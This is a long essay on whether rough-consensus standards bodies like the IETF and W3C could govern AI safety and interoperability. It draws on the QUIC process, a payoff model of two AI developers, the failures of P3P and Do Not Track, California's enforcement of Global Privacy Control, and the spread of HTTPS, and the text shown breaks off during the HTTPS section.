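# Whether rough-consensus standards bodies could govern AI interoperability and safety

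## How internet standards bodies work and why anyone follows them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) are standards bodies, organisations that publish shared technical specifications. Most of the IETF's specifications are protocols, the rules machines follow to exchange data. They cover addressing, routing, email and browsers' requests for pages. The W3C works on the web, including browser features and guidelines for making pages accessible to disabled people. Neither body can fine anyone, and anyone may ignore its specifications. Even so, much of the internet runs on them, and a phone can exchange data with a bank's server even though the two makers have never been in contact.

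Artificial intelligence now raises similar problems. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools, services or other agents, need common formats to connect. Publishers and platforms want a shared way to label AI-generated media. Developers and governments disagree about how safe a system must be. In *The IETF World of Standardisation*, lecture slides for Cambridge students, Crowcroft (2026) asks what a standards organisation for AI could and should look like, and suggests it could work on transparency, or on safety rules like those for electrical goods, chemicals and food. Whether the IETF's approach could work for AI depends a good deal on why people follow its standards voluntarily now.

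### From Internet-Draft to RFC

An IETF specification begins as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can post. Under *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a working-group draft that restates the IETF's procedure, Internet-Drafts have no formal status, and vendors should not claim to comply with them. A draft lapses after six months unless its authors revise it. To advance it, they usually need a working group, which is open to anyone and has a charter that sets its scope. If no suitable group exists, proponents often hold a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session to find out whether enough people would do the work. Once there is a group, its chairs can adopt the draft as the group's starting text.

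QUIC, an encrypted protocol that carries web traffic and reduces the delay in setting up a connection, followed this process. According to the public record of *QUIC* (Iyengar and Thomson, 2021), the working group posted version 00 of its own draft on 28 November 2016, replacing an individual draft. Thirty-four revisions followed. On 9 June 2020 the chairs opened a working group last call, in which participants say whether the text is ready and raise any remaining problems. In September the chairs sent it to an Area Director, who manages one field of the IETF's work. Anyone could comment during an IETF-wide last call on six related QUIC documents, which ran from 21 October to 16 November. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the Area Directors and the IETF chair, then reviewed the text and approved it on 3 February 2021.

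The IETF published *QUIC* as RFC 9000 on 27 May 2021, four and a half years after the group's first draft. That is not slow for the IETF. Crowcroft says its standards take between one and thirty years, and cites a programming interface for transport services that grew out of a project ending in 2013 and was published in January 2025.

RFC stands for "Request for Comments", and not all RFCs are standards. Some are experimental, and some only offer information or opinion. Standards-track RFCs start as Proposed Standards, as QUIC did, and a few later become Internet Standards.

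The W3C's process is broadly similar to the IETF's. A working group drafts in public, and the finished document is called a Recommendation. The two bodies differ more in their organisation, since the W3C has members, unlike the IETF, and in how they define agreement.

### Rough consensus

The IETF has no members, so nobody could say who would be entitled to vote. Its participants have also made not voting a principle. In 1992 the network researcher Dave Clark told an IETF meeting that its people rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code".

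Resnick (2014) explains rough consensus in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282). A working group must address every objection, but it can proceed even if some objectors remain unsatisfied. Asking whether everyone is happy with a proposal invites endless complaints, so Resnick recommends that the chair ask who cannot live with it and why. The group then works through those reasons.

In one example, someone objects that protocol X is a hack and that protocol Y is cleaner and easier to code. Others reply that they already have a lot of code resembling X, and that Y, though more elegant, is untested and might not interoperate. Everyone concedes that the objector has a point, but the group keeps X because it considers the risk of Y worse than the flaws of X. Since the group has answered the objection, the chair may declare rough consensus without any change to the text, even while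 the objector is still protesting.

Rough consensus depends little on how many people are on each side. Suppose a hundred people call a protocol ready, but a few object that it will congest the network and has no way to back off. If nobody addresses the objection, there is no consensus. Or suppose five experts have settled a question, and the one dissenter recruits a hundred colleagues to post messages of support. If none of them answers when the chair asks what new information they have, Resnick would let the chair find consensus for the five, though "rough in the extreme". For the same reason, IETF participants hum for or against a proposal instead of raising their hands. The hum is meant only to show the chair where to start the discussion, but Resnick complains that more and more people treat it as an anonymous vote, and that some chairs simply go with the loudest hum.

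In one such dispute, over QUIC, network operators wanted the protocol to expose some information about traffic, while privacy advocates and many implementers wanted it to expose as little as possible. They settled on an optional "spin bit" from which an operator can estimate delay (Nottingham, 2024, *Consensus in Internet Standards*). Neither side was enthusiastic. The chairs reported to the IESG that nobody had voiced discontent, but two IESG members abstained over the spin bit. One of them, Warren Kumari, wrote, "I understand that I'm in the rough here", IETF slang for being outside the rough consensus, and added that the protocol's benefits outweighed the concern.

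The W3C defines consensus more strictly. As Nottingham describes it, a decision there needs substantial support and no sustained objection. A chair can still record dissent and move on, but a dissenter may file a Formal Objection, which sets up a Council to hear the appeal. Nottingham worries that groups avoid dissent for fear of a Formal Objection and get stuck. *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), an individual draft with no formal standing, draws a similar contrast between the IETF and the formal international bodies ISO and IEC. The IETF can decide over a well-founded, sustained objection if the alternatives are worse, which would not count as consensus under the ISO/IEC definition.

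Much therefore depends on the chair, who has to judge whether an answer was good enough. Participants can appeal, though Resnick concedes that the case of five against a hundred would be incredibly difficult for an appeals body to resolve. The process also assumes good faith, and Nottingham lists "consensus by exhaustion" among its failures, where the people most willing to keep arguing get their way. They tend to be those with the most invested in the result. A further assumption, which internet engineers seldom need to spell out, is that objections have technical answers. A chair can find that a worry about congestion has one, but it is harder to see how a chair could find that about a disagreement over how much risk the public should bear.

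### Running code

"Running code" means working implementations, which participants take as evidence that a specification is usable. The best evidence comes from independent implementations, where two teams that share no code build from the text alone and then connect their products. If the connection fails, either one team has made a mistake or the text can be read two ways, and the group can fix the problem before anyone depends on the specification. By September 2020, more than twenty implementations of QUIC were taking part in such tests, including those from all the major browsers.

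The IETF requires less running code than its motto, "rough consensus and running code", implies. According to Salz and Bradner, a Proposed Standard usually needs no implementation, although having one is a strong argument for it. For an Internet Standard, the IESG expects at least two independent implementations that interoperate, wide deployment and a record of successful operation. Nottingham and Resnick add that a chair may consider implementers' interest when judging support, and that existing code counts for more than a company's stated intention to implement.

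Interoperation shows that a standard's text is clear and that people can build what it describes, but not that the result is secure. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) gives the example of WEP, an early encryption scheme for Wi-Fi that used its cipher badly. Access points and laptops from different makers worked together using WEP, and it spread widely with the flaw in place.

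### Voluntary adoption

Internet specifications are full of requirements marked "MUST", but nobody can penalise a company for violating one. Newcomers to the IETF sometimes expect that publishing a specification as an RFC will make people comply, and the stock reply is the title of Nottingham (2024), *There Are No Standards Police*. Nottingham notes that for every HTTP or HTML, hundreds of standards documents never caught on.

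Nottingham, who has helped steer IETF groups including QUIC's, regards voluntary adoption as a strength and calls it a "proving function". If publication alone made a specification compulsory, he argues, businesses would use underhanded tactics to influence the text, trolls would try to subvert it and governments would try to steer it. They do some of this already, but the stakes are lower because the market can reject the result. The process can therefore be fairly light, and a working group can fail without doing much harm. The argument is persuasive for a new message format, because if the format fails, everyone is where they were before. It is weaker for a safety measure, because the hazard remains if the market rejects the measure.

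Four months earlier, Nottingham had defended what looks like the opposite position. *Technical Standards Bodies are Regulators* (Nottingham, 2023) places the IETF and W3C beside bodies such as the US Federal Trade Commission. It says they regulate through "architecture", which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig listed with law, norms and markets as one of the forces that constrain behaviour. Law threatens punishment after the act, whereas architecture limits what a person can do in the first place. A website whose owner rejects HTTP gets no visitors, so nobody has to monitor or fine the owner. The IETF and W3C do not formally test conformance or certify products.

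The two essays are compatible because a standard can become less voluntary over time. It is voluntary when published, but if everyone has adopted it ten years later, it is hardly voluntary, because the adopters have made it hard to refuse. This only works for rules whose breach stops something from functioning. In Nottingham's example, a browser can block third-party cookies, the small files that let one company follow a user across many sites, but no protocol can stop a site from misusing data that the user has given it directly. Nottingham thinks law is better suited to preventing that misuse.

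### What makes a protocol spread

Thaler and Aboba, writing for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's overall design, compared eight case studies to learn why some protocols succeed. Two conditions stood out: the protocol must meet a real need, and people must be able to deploy it gradually, with early adopters benefiting before the rest of the internet follows.

The first condition is hard to meet because each organisation that must change something has to gain more than it loses. Inter-domain multicast, which let a sender transmit one stream to many receivers in different networks, failed this test. It saved capacity, but every router along the way had to support it. Applications got most of the benefit, while network operators bore much of the burden, including lost revenue for those that charged customers by bandwidth. Network address translation, which lets several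 devices share one internet address, met the condition because whoever installed it benefited at once and needed nobody's permission.

When competing proposals have similar value, freely available code can decide which one succeeds. Many people think it is why IPv4, the addressing system that most of the internet came to use, beat Novell's IPX, which was arguably the better design at the start. Good design had little effect on early success, and Thaler and Aboba remark that many successful protocols would not pass IESG review today. Security also had little effect, since attackers take little interest in a protocol until it has users. Early HTTP, for example, succeeded even though it sent passwords unencrypted.

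Thaler and Aboba looked at eight cases, which they describe as a sampling, and they acknowledge that failed designs can have the same favourable features, so the cases cannot establish a general rule. Still, the pattern they found gives reason to doubt that a safety standard would spread on its merits. They warn that if a protocol takes more money and effort than it returns until others adopt it, the first adopters may lose their investment. One of the solutions they mention is for a government to provide the incentive, for example by mandating particular cryptographic algorithms or, as Japan did, by running a programme to encourage IPv6, the successor to IPv4.

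### Four ways a standard comes to bind

A voluntary standard can become hard to refuse, most often because companies benefit from adopting it, which is known as market pull. For example, a company implements HTTP because that is how it reaches people with browsers. Each new adopter makes the standard more valuable to the next, and no one needs to monitor compliance because companies that don't follow the standard mostly harm themselves.

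Gatekeepers can get a standard adopted when market demand does not. These are firms that control access to users, such as browser makers and mailbox providers, and they can refuse to serve anyone who ignores a standard or warn users away from them. The same position lets gatekeepers kill a standard by refusing to implement it. In *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards*, Nottingham (2026) recalls an engineer from a very large technology company publicly announcing that its product would not implement a specification, clearly implying that the working group need not bother. Nottingham grants that engineers often have good reasons to decline. He objects to refusals that merely suit a powerful firm, which are hard to distinguish from the others because most take the form of raised concerns and postponed reviews.

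Law and contract are a third route to adoption. In the US, OMB Circular A-119 encourages federal agencies to prefer consensus standards in what they buy, and a 2012 EU regulation contains similar guidance. Regulators based many accessibility requirements on W3C work that had begun years before they noticed it. Nottingham prefers this order, in which a standard proves itself first and a regulator then accepts conformity as initial evidence that a firm has met a legal duty. He allows that in such cases "perhaps we do sometimes have standards police". He worries about governments choosing a specification in advance and making it mandatory, because the market then loses its chance to reject a bad one. In 2024 he cited MIMI, an IETF effort on messaging between rival apps, as an example of the approach he prefers, because it might come to satisfy the EU's Digital Markets Act but the law did not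 depend on its success.

Professional norms are the least formal of the four. Computers that send data over TCP, the internet's main transport protocol before QUIC, are supposed to slow down when the network is crowded. A sender that keeps going at full speed benefits itself and harms everyone else. Crowcroft notes in lecture slides that network engineers frown on this, and he describes the operational internet as a weak anarchy with a strong tendency towards social good. The slides are weak evidence of how much this disapproval changes behaviour. Such a norm presumably works best among people who know one another and can see what the others' equipment is doing.

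### An example with two developers

A small model with invented numbers shows why some standards need no enforcement. Two AI developers each choose a message format for their agents. Each gains 3 if the formats match and 0 if they differ. Once both use the same format, a developer that switches alone falls from 3 to 0, so neither switches. A standards body only has to help them agree on a format. If a better format appears later, whichever developer switches first gets nothing until the other follows. Compatibility with the old format removes that risk, which is one reason Thaler and Aboba favour it.

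Suppose the two developers are considering a safety measure. A developer who adopts it gives up 2, and each adoption benefits both developers by 1.5, since both suffer if either one's system causes an accident. If both adopt, each gains 3 and gives up 2, for a net gain of 1. If only A adopts, A gains 1.5 and gives up 2, for a net loss of 0.5, while B gains 1.5 without giving up anything. The table shows A's result in each case, and B's results are the same with the roles reversed.

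| | A adopts | A does not adopt | A does not adopt and pays a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B adopts | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B does not adopt | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

Without a penalty, A does better by 0.5 if it stays out, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither adopts and both end with 0, when each could have had 1 if both had adopted. Publishing an excellent specification does not change these payoffs. A penalty of 1 for staying out makes adopting better by 0.5 whatever the other does, so both adopt, and each keeps the full 1 because neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 0.5 would be enough if it were certain. But if the gatekeeper or regulator catches a non-adopter less than half the time, the expected penalty falls below 0.5 and again neither adopts. The success of safety standards therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can check compliance.

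The model leaves out several things that could make voluntary adoption work. Developers interact more than once. If each adopts the safety measure only for as long as the other does, cheating brings 1.5 today and nothing afterwards, while continuing to cooperate brings 1 in every round. Cooperation can then hold if each developer values the next round at least a third as much as the current one, though this also requires each to see what the other is doing. Liability for accidents would penalize developers who don't adopt, while a good reputation or customers willing to pay more for a safer product would reward those who do. A private reward worth more than 0.5 would make a developer want the measure anyway. The payoffs are also based on the assumption that the measure is worth having, and a penalty would be just as effective at making both developers adopt a useless one.

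## P3P and Do Not Track: web privacy standards that sites ignored

A website can misuse its visitors' data and still work. The W3C has twice tried to write privacy standards despite this, both times with major browser makers taking part. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), published in 2002, gave sites a format for describing what they did with visitors' data, but thousands of sites filled it in with false or meaningless codes. Do Not Track, which a W3C group worked on from 2011 to 2019, let visitors ask companies not to track them across the web, and most sites ignored it.

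### P3P and Internet Explorer's cookie check

Few people read privacy policies, so P3P's designers wanted software to read them instead. A site would publish its policy as a structured file, using a fixed vocabulary to state what data it collected, why, who received the data and how long the site kept it. The user's browser would compare the file with the user's preferences and, if they didn't match, warn the user or block the site's cookies.

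Fetching a file before accepting a cookie takes time, so the standard also allowed a compact policy, a line of short codes that the site sent with the cookie. TEL stood for telemarketing, PHY for a postal address or similar details, and IND for keeping data indefinitely. Adding an "o" to TEL meant the user could opt out. The specification required sites to write these codes in good faith and to publish a corresponding full policy.

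Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 used P3P compact policies to filter cookies. By default, the browser rejected any third-party cookie that came without a compact policy, or whose policy codes described collecting personally identifiable information without giving the user a choice. Advertising networks therefore had to send some codes for their cookies to be accepted, and many site administrators adopted compact policies for that reason.

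In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) tested how reliable the codes were. They visited 55,636 web addresses, most of them from the cache of a privacy search engine, and collected compact policies from 33,139. Their software could not tell whether a policy matched a site's actual practices, so it looked for undefined codes, missing required information, and contradictions, such as claiming both to store nothing and to keep data indefinitely. It found at least one error in 11,176 policies, or 34%. The share falls to 24% if each domain counts once, because a few large hosts repeated the same mistakes across many sites. The software could catch only some kinds of error. In addition, 79% of the sites with compact policies lacked the full policy that P3P required.

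Some of the errors were typing mistakes, but others look deliberate. Amazon's entire compact policy was AMZN, and Facebook's, when the researchers looked in 2009, was HONK. Neither code means anything in P3P, but Internet Explorer accepted cookies with either one because it checked only for combinations of codes it classed as unsatisfactory and ignored any code it did not recognise. If Facebook had sent no policy, the browser would have rejected its cookies on other companies' sites. Only 381 of the 33,139 policies would have failed the browser's default check.

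Microsoft's own support site recommended one of the workarounds, an invalid string of three codes, to developers whose cookies Internet Explorer was blocking by mistake. Leon and colleagues found that string 2,756 times, in nearly a quarter of the faulty policies. A blog at the technology publisher O'Reilly recommended a longer string, which contained no detectable error and appeared 4,360 times. The researchers examined 30 of the sites that used it. Half had no privacy policy they could find, and none of the policies at the other half properly matched the codes.

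The browser checked whether a site supplied a statement, not whether the statement was true. A company could pass the check by changing what it did with data, which might cost it money, or by copying a line of text, which was free and worked just as well. Leon and colleagues thought a stricter check would reduce the errors they had measured, but acknowledged that errors that were harder to detect might increase. The popularity of the O'Reilly string suggests that these errors would have increased, because no browser can check what a company does with data on its own servers.

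Certifiers and regulators could have checked sites' P3P policies but did little. TRUSTe, which certified sites' privacy practices, had given its seal to 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of those policies contained errors. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding. The US Federal Trade Commission appeared to have the power to pursue companies over deceptive codes, but by 2010 it had not done so.

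### Do Not Track and the meaning of tracking

Do Not Track was much simpler than P3P, and it sent information from the browser to the site rather than from the site to the browser. When a user turned it on, the browser added one line, "DNT: 1", to every request it made, including requests to advertising companies embedded in the page. Internet Explorer and Safari supported it by April 2011 and Chrome by November 2012, according to the technology news site LWN. The line was only a request, like a robots.txt file listing the crawlers a site does not want. It did not block anything, and each company that received it decided how to respond.

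The W3C formed its Tracking Protection Working Group in September 2011 to specify the Do Not Track header and what a site should do on receiving it. The group had substantially finished the header by 2013, but agreeing on how sites should respond was much harder. Advertising companies were willing to stop using people's browsing history to choose advertisements, but wanted to keep collecting the data for purposes such as market research. Privacy advocates wanted most of the collection to stop, because a person who dislikes being tracked gains little from seeing less relevant advertisements. The group also had to decide whether a site tracks its own visitors when it records what they read, and whether two brands with the same owner count as one site.

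A chair could not resolve these objections on technical grounds. An advertising company may be right that a definition will cost it revenue, and an advocate may also be right that a weaker definition would leave users with nothing.

In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send Do Not Track by default. The group's draft required the signal to reflect the user's own choice, and advertisers argued that a setting most people had never touched reflected only Microsoft's. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification and a co-founder of the Apache web server project, wrote a patch that made Apache ignore the header when it came from Internet Explorer 10. Yahoo announced that it would ignore it too. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which runs the industry's self-regulation, said that its members need not honour a signal set by a browser maker. The objection was reasonable on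 its face, but it also protected a lot of revenue, because honouring the signal costs far more when a leading browser sends it for all its users than when only a small minority of users send it. Microsoft dropped the default in 2015.

The advertising alliance left the W3C group in 2013, as did Peter Swire, one of the group's chairs. The W3C's chief executive promised to continue "with renewed momentum", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort*, but Swire and others doubted that the effort would succeed. Twitter and Pinterest committed to honouring the Do Not Track signal on their own, but each had to make its own rules about which kinds of tracking to stop, as *The End of Do Not Track*, a commentary on the deadlock, points out.

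The group eventually defined tracking, roughly, as collecting data about a person's activity across sites that different parties control, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. A separate document, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), set out practices "to which a server may claim adherence". The header specification also included a response that a site could use to confirm its tracking status. As with P3P, the browser would have had to rely on the site's own statement.

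Few sites supported Do Not Track. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 and published the specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, as a Note, which is not a standard. The Note cites insufficient deployment and no sign of planned support. Yet the year before, W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) had reported that all the major browsers had implemented the header. Members of the group were unsure how to describe what had gone wrong. A message from Seltzer, of the W3C, contains a draft explanation that too few W3C members were willing to implement the standard, along with a suggestion that it was sites that were unwilling. The suggestion fits the history better, because browsers sent the header and servers received it intact, but companies could ignore it without breaking anything.

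Apple removed the setting from Safari a month after the group closed. By then the setting could do slight harm, because companies can combine it with other details to recognise the same user again, according to a University of Oxford explainer (2020). Mozilla, which had been among the first to offer Do Not Track, removed it from Firefox in early 2025.

### Global Privacy Control

By then Firefox had a replacement, Global Privacy Control (GPC), which is also a single line that a browser adds to its requests, "Sec-GPC: 1". Two privacy researchers, Ashkan Soltani and Sebastian Zimmeck, proposed it with a group of publishers, browser makers and campaigners, according to the *Technical Report* (2025) on Google's Privacy Sandbox, a set of proposals for web advertising. GPC is technically almost identical to Do Not Track, but it also lets users in California exercise a legal right.

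The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents tell a business to stop selling or sharing their personal information, and a business that receives a Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal must treat it as that request. The Act also supplies the definitions that the W3C group fought over. It defines a sale as a transfer "for monetary or other valuable consideration", and sharing as a transfer for advertising based on a person's activity across different websites and services, whether or not anyone pays. The Act exempts many smaller businesses, and it lets a site keep passing data to service providers whose contracts forbid them to use it for their own purposes. These rules are narrower than many privacy advocates wanted from Do Not Track, but they did not need the advertising industry's agreement.

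California's rules also leave less room for the argument that advertisers used against Microsoft. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a signal counts if it comes in a commonly used format and the browser maker makes clear, in the browser's settings or in a public disclosure, that the signal opts the user out.

The first well-known penalty came in 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in a settlement with the state. The web-tracking survey *SoK* (2025) credits this case with establishing that ignoring GPC violates the Act. A settlement binds only the company that signs it, but other companies could see what the state was willing to pursue. Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026, according to The Record's *Big tech fails to opt out users requesting not to be tracked*. In November the delivery company FedEx agreed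 to pay $2.975 million, partly for failing to honour opt-out signals. According to *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), an announcement by the state privacy agency CalPrivacy, FedEx must also test every quarter whether its opt-outs work.

Another law, the California Legislature's *AB 566* (the Opt Me Out Act), passed in October 2025 and requires every browser to include an easy-to-find setting that sends an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo already had one, and the larger browser makers have been adding theirs as the deadline approaches, apparently with little market demand. Microsoft began rolling out GPC in Edge in October 2026 (Marteklas, 2026, *Lepiej późno niż wcale*). Apple added it to a test version of Safari, where it was switched off and placed in the Advanced tab (Heer, 2026, *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for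 Global Privacy Control*). Google has been preparing a setting for Chrome that will probably appear only where the law requires it (Cubbins, 2026, *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required by law*).

### How many sites obey

Researchers cannot look inside a company's servers, so they measure compliance indirectly. Many sites record a visitor's choice in a consent string, a short code that advertising companies can read. If a browser sends a Global Privacy Control signal and the string does not change to "opted out", the site has probably failed to process the signal.

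Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, applied a test of this kind to 11,708 sites. Only about a third of the sites that appeared to sell or share data had any such record of the visitor's choice. Of those, 44% opted the visitor out in every record in December 2023, and 45% did so in April 2024. Confirmed compliers were therefore roughly 15% of the sites that appeared to sell or share data, and the strings don't show what most of the others did.

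For *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular sites from California internet addresses in late 2025. Of the 1,310 sites with the older of the industry's two main consent strings, 47% set it to "opted out" when they received a GPC signal, as did 47% of the 1,092 sites with the newer one. One earlier study had found about the same rate for the older string, but the rate for the newer one had risen from 15% in April 2024.

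A correct consent string does not by itself stop tracking, so Aziz and Wilson also looked at what happened afterwards. In their baseline visits, 83% of advertisers never received a consent string. They then opted out by three methods, including GPC, and counted tracking pixels, which are invisible images that report a visit to another company. Depending on the method, 57% to 64% of sites loaded fewer pixels than before, but only 5% to 7% stopped loading them altogether. Some of the remaining traffic may be legal because it goes to service providers, but the contracts that give companies that status are private.

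The privacy firm webXray produced more dramatic figures when it audited over 7,000 sites in March 2026 with GPC switched on. It reported that Google kept tracking in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (2026) reports that Google called the audit a misunderstanding of how its products work, and that Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operational purposes. The companies have a point about the method, since California law restricts selling and sharing data but does not forbid setting a cookie. The finding about Meta is harder to dismiss, because webXray reported that Meta's tracking code never checked for the signal.

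Since January 2026, California has also required sites to confirm to users that they have honoured the signal. In *GPC Opt Out*, the web designer Grigsby (2026) complains that many consent banners do this so confusingly that the confusion may be intentional. Even with a clear confirmation, users would have to take the site's word for it, as they did with P3P. The agency alleged that FedEx had falsely stated that it did not sell or share personal information.

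### Missing incentives or missing agreement

Sites ignored Do Not Track mostly because they lacked incentives to honour it. A site that honoured it gave up advertising income while its competitors kept theirs, and the benefit went to users. Adopters were worse off than in the two-developer example, where each developer that adopted the safety measure received at least part of the benefit. California passed a law about Do Not Track, but Hausladen and colleagues note that it only required sites to say whether they complied with the signal. A site could satisfy the law by stating that it ignored the signal.

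P3P complicates this explanation, because sites had a strong incentive to adopt it. Internet Explorer would block their cookies if they sent no P3P codes, and by 2010 nearly half of the hundred most-visited sites were sending codes. But the incentive rewarded sites for sending codes whether or not the codes were accurate. To get honest policies, Microsoft would have needed to penalise false ones, and it had no way to identify them.

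Sites can be penalized for ignoring GPC itself, and compliance does seem to have risen. Hausladen and colleagues cite an earlier study that found only 12% of sites respecting GPC in August 2022, the month of the Sephora settlement. Sixteen months later, they measured 44%. The two studies chose their sites differently, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Compliance has been fairly flat since then, and one reason may be that the risk of a fine is low. If a company had a 1% chance each year of a penalty the size of FedEx's, its expected cost would be about $30,000 a year, which a large site could easily recover by selling data.

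The other explanation, that people hadn't agreed on what the terms meant, looks weaker at first. P3P had a detailed vocabulary, yet companies sent HONK. Some administrators did misunderstand the codes, and Leon and colleagues suspected that many did not realise an email address counts as identifying information. But confusion does not explain thousands of copies of a string advertised as a way past the filter. The Do Not Track group also finished its definitions, and sites still did not adopt them, although this is an imperfect test because much of the advertising industry had left by then. But Twitter and Pinterest had acted without an agreed definition because they were willing to, while unwilling companies had good reason to prolong the argument.

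Even so, regulators can only penalize conduct that has been defined. California could pursue Sephora for selling data after receiving an opt-out, but it could not have pursued the company for "tracking" while nobody agreed what the word covered. Legislation did not end the arguments over meaning. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) opened a rulemaking to name GPC expressly in the regulations and to clarify how opt-out signals apply to pseudonymous profiles and to cookie syncing, in which companies match their separate identifiers for the same person. Advertisers can object, as they could in the W3C group, until 20 January 2027. The agency can then decide against them, and any resulting rules will apply to them even if they withdraw from the process.

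The browser law will test how much the fines have changed sites' behavior. Once every browser offers the setting, more Californians are likely to use it, and each site that obeys will have less data to sell. Under the law, browser makers are not liable for what sites do with the signal, so the state will still have to catch the sites that ignore it.

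## HTTPS: a security standard that browsers made unavoidable

A site that ignored Do Not Track lost nothing, because browsers kept loading its pages. But browser makers penalized sites that lacked HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol. Over about a decade they withheld new features from those sites, labelled them "Not secure" and, in Chrome's case, showed a warning before loading them. In 2015 more than half of the pages people loaded in Chrome were unencrypted, compared with only a few in a hundred now.

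### What HTTPS protects and what a certificate does

When someone opens a page over plain HTTP, the operator of any network along the way can read and change it. HTTPS encrypts the traffic and lets the browser detect tampering and check that the server belongs to the domain in the address bar. Felt, Barnes and colleagues (2017) point out in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that an eavesdropper may still see the server's name and the size of the messages. HTTPS also doesn't show that a site's owner is honest, since a fraudster can get a certificate for a domain as easily as anyone else.

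A certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain. A certificate authority, which may be a company or a nonprofit, signs it after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Each browser comes with a list of root certificates from authorities that its maker trusts. (C2PA, a provenance format for AI-generated media, relies on similar lists.) An authority's root certificate signs an intermediate certificate, which in turn signs the site's own, and the browser follows this chain up to a root it trusts (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*). If it can't, it shows the user a full-page warning.

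Any trusted certificate authority can normally issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless authority endangers every site on the web, including those that have never dealt with it.

### Why sites put it off

Netscape introduced HTTPS in about 1994, and the IETF described it in an RFC in May 2000. Sites used it mainly for payments and passwords. Fifteen years after the RFC, most ordinary browsing was still unencrypted.

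Cost was one reason. In 2015 the five largest commercial authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain name and $766 for one covering all of a domain's subdomains, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). Cheaper certificates often had drawbacks. StartCom gave them away for non-commercial use but charged to revoke them, which caused trouble when a serious bug called Heartbleed forced many sites to revoke their certificates.

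Certificates were also a nuisance to install and renew. Even when the authority issued one immediately, administrators often needed more than an hour to install it, and they had to repeat the work every year or so. A 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite found that only 45% of certificates were correctly configured, and about 13% were configured so badly that some visitors could not reach the site. Owners let about a fifth of certificates lapse. A lapsed certificate triggers a browser warning, but plain HTTP triggered none at that time, so a site with a lapsed certificate could look more dangerous than one that had never used HTTPS.

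Visitors got most of the benefit from HTTPS. If an internet provider records which articles its customers read, for example, the newspaper loses nothing. Some providers inserted advertisements into other people's pages, which gave sites a reason to want HTTPS, but many owners expected it to cost them money. The technology site CNET had worried about slower pages, lower search rankings and lower advertising rates. It found that all three improved after it switched, according to Justia's live blog of Google's 2017 developer conference. Google was unlikely to invite a company whose switch had gone badly, so this is weak evidence about sites in general.

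### Let's Encrypt and ACME

Two groups, one at Mozilla and the other at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, set out separately to remove the cost and nuisance of certificates. They joined forces in 2013 and formed a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run a free certificate authority called Let's Encrypt. It opened to the public on 3 December 2015.

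Its certificates are free because no human takes part in issuing them. Software on the site's server talks to the authority through a protocol called ACME, in these steps:

1. The server's software creates an account key and registers the public half with Let's Encrypt.
2. It sends an order naming the domains that the certificate should cover.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random token and a choice of ways to prove control of each domain.
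4. In the most common method, the software puts the token in a file at a set address on the site.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file. Only someone who controls the site could have put it there, so the authority accepts this as proof.
6. The software sends a formal signing request, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate.

The certificates last only 90 days, partly to push administrators into automating renewal, since few people want to do it by hand every quarter.

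Let's Encrypt launched with a version of ACME that its own team had designed. The IETF later improved the protocol and standardised it as RFC 8555. During standardisation, a formal analysis uncovered some subtle weaknesses in authentication, and a security review led the IETF to replace requests that had no authentication. Other faults emerged in use. In early 2018, the researcher Franz Rosén found that one method of proving control of a domain was unsafe on many shared hosting services, where a customer could upload certificates for domains belonging to others. Let's Encrypt disabled the method immediately and later replaced it.

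Let's Encrypt also avoided a problem that had held back DANE, a rival design published in 2012. DANE would have let domain owners vouch for their own keys without a certificate authority, but no major browser supported it. Sites therefore had no reason to adopt it, and browser makers had no reason to support it while no sites used it. Let's Encrypt got IdenTrust, an established authority, to sign its intermediate certificate, so nearly every existing browser accepted its certificates from the start. Thaler and Aboba found this kind of gradual deployment in successful protocols.

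By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all other authorities combined. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 popular sites from 2015 and found that the number without encryption fell from 62,142 to 20,362. By the end, 30,229 of the sites used Let's Encrypt. But the commercial authority Comodo had also gained more than 14,000 sites, so Let's Encrypt's free certificates were not the whole cause. The service cost about $3 million to run in 2018, and corporate sponsors supplied 83% of the funding.

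### Search ranking, new features and "Not secure"

Google's search engine had begun to favour encrypted sites slightly in August 2014, more than a year before Let's Encrypt opened, using what the company called "a very lightweight signal". Felt and colleagues say only that this encourages adoption "in theory", and they do not measure its effect.

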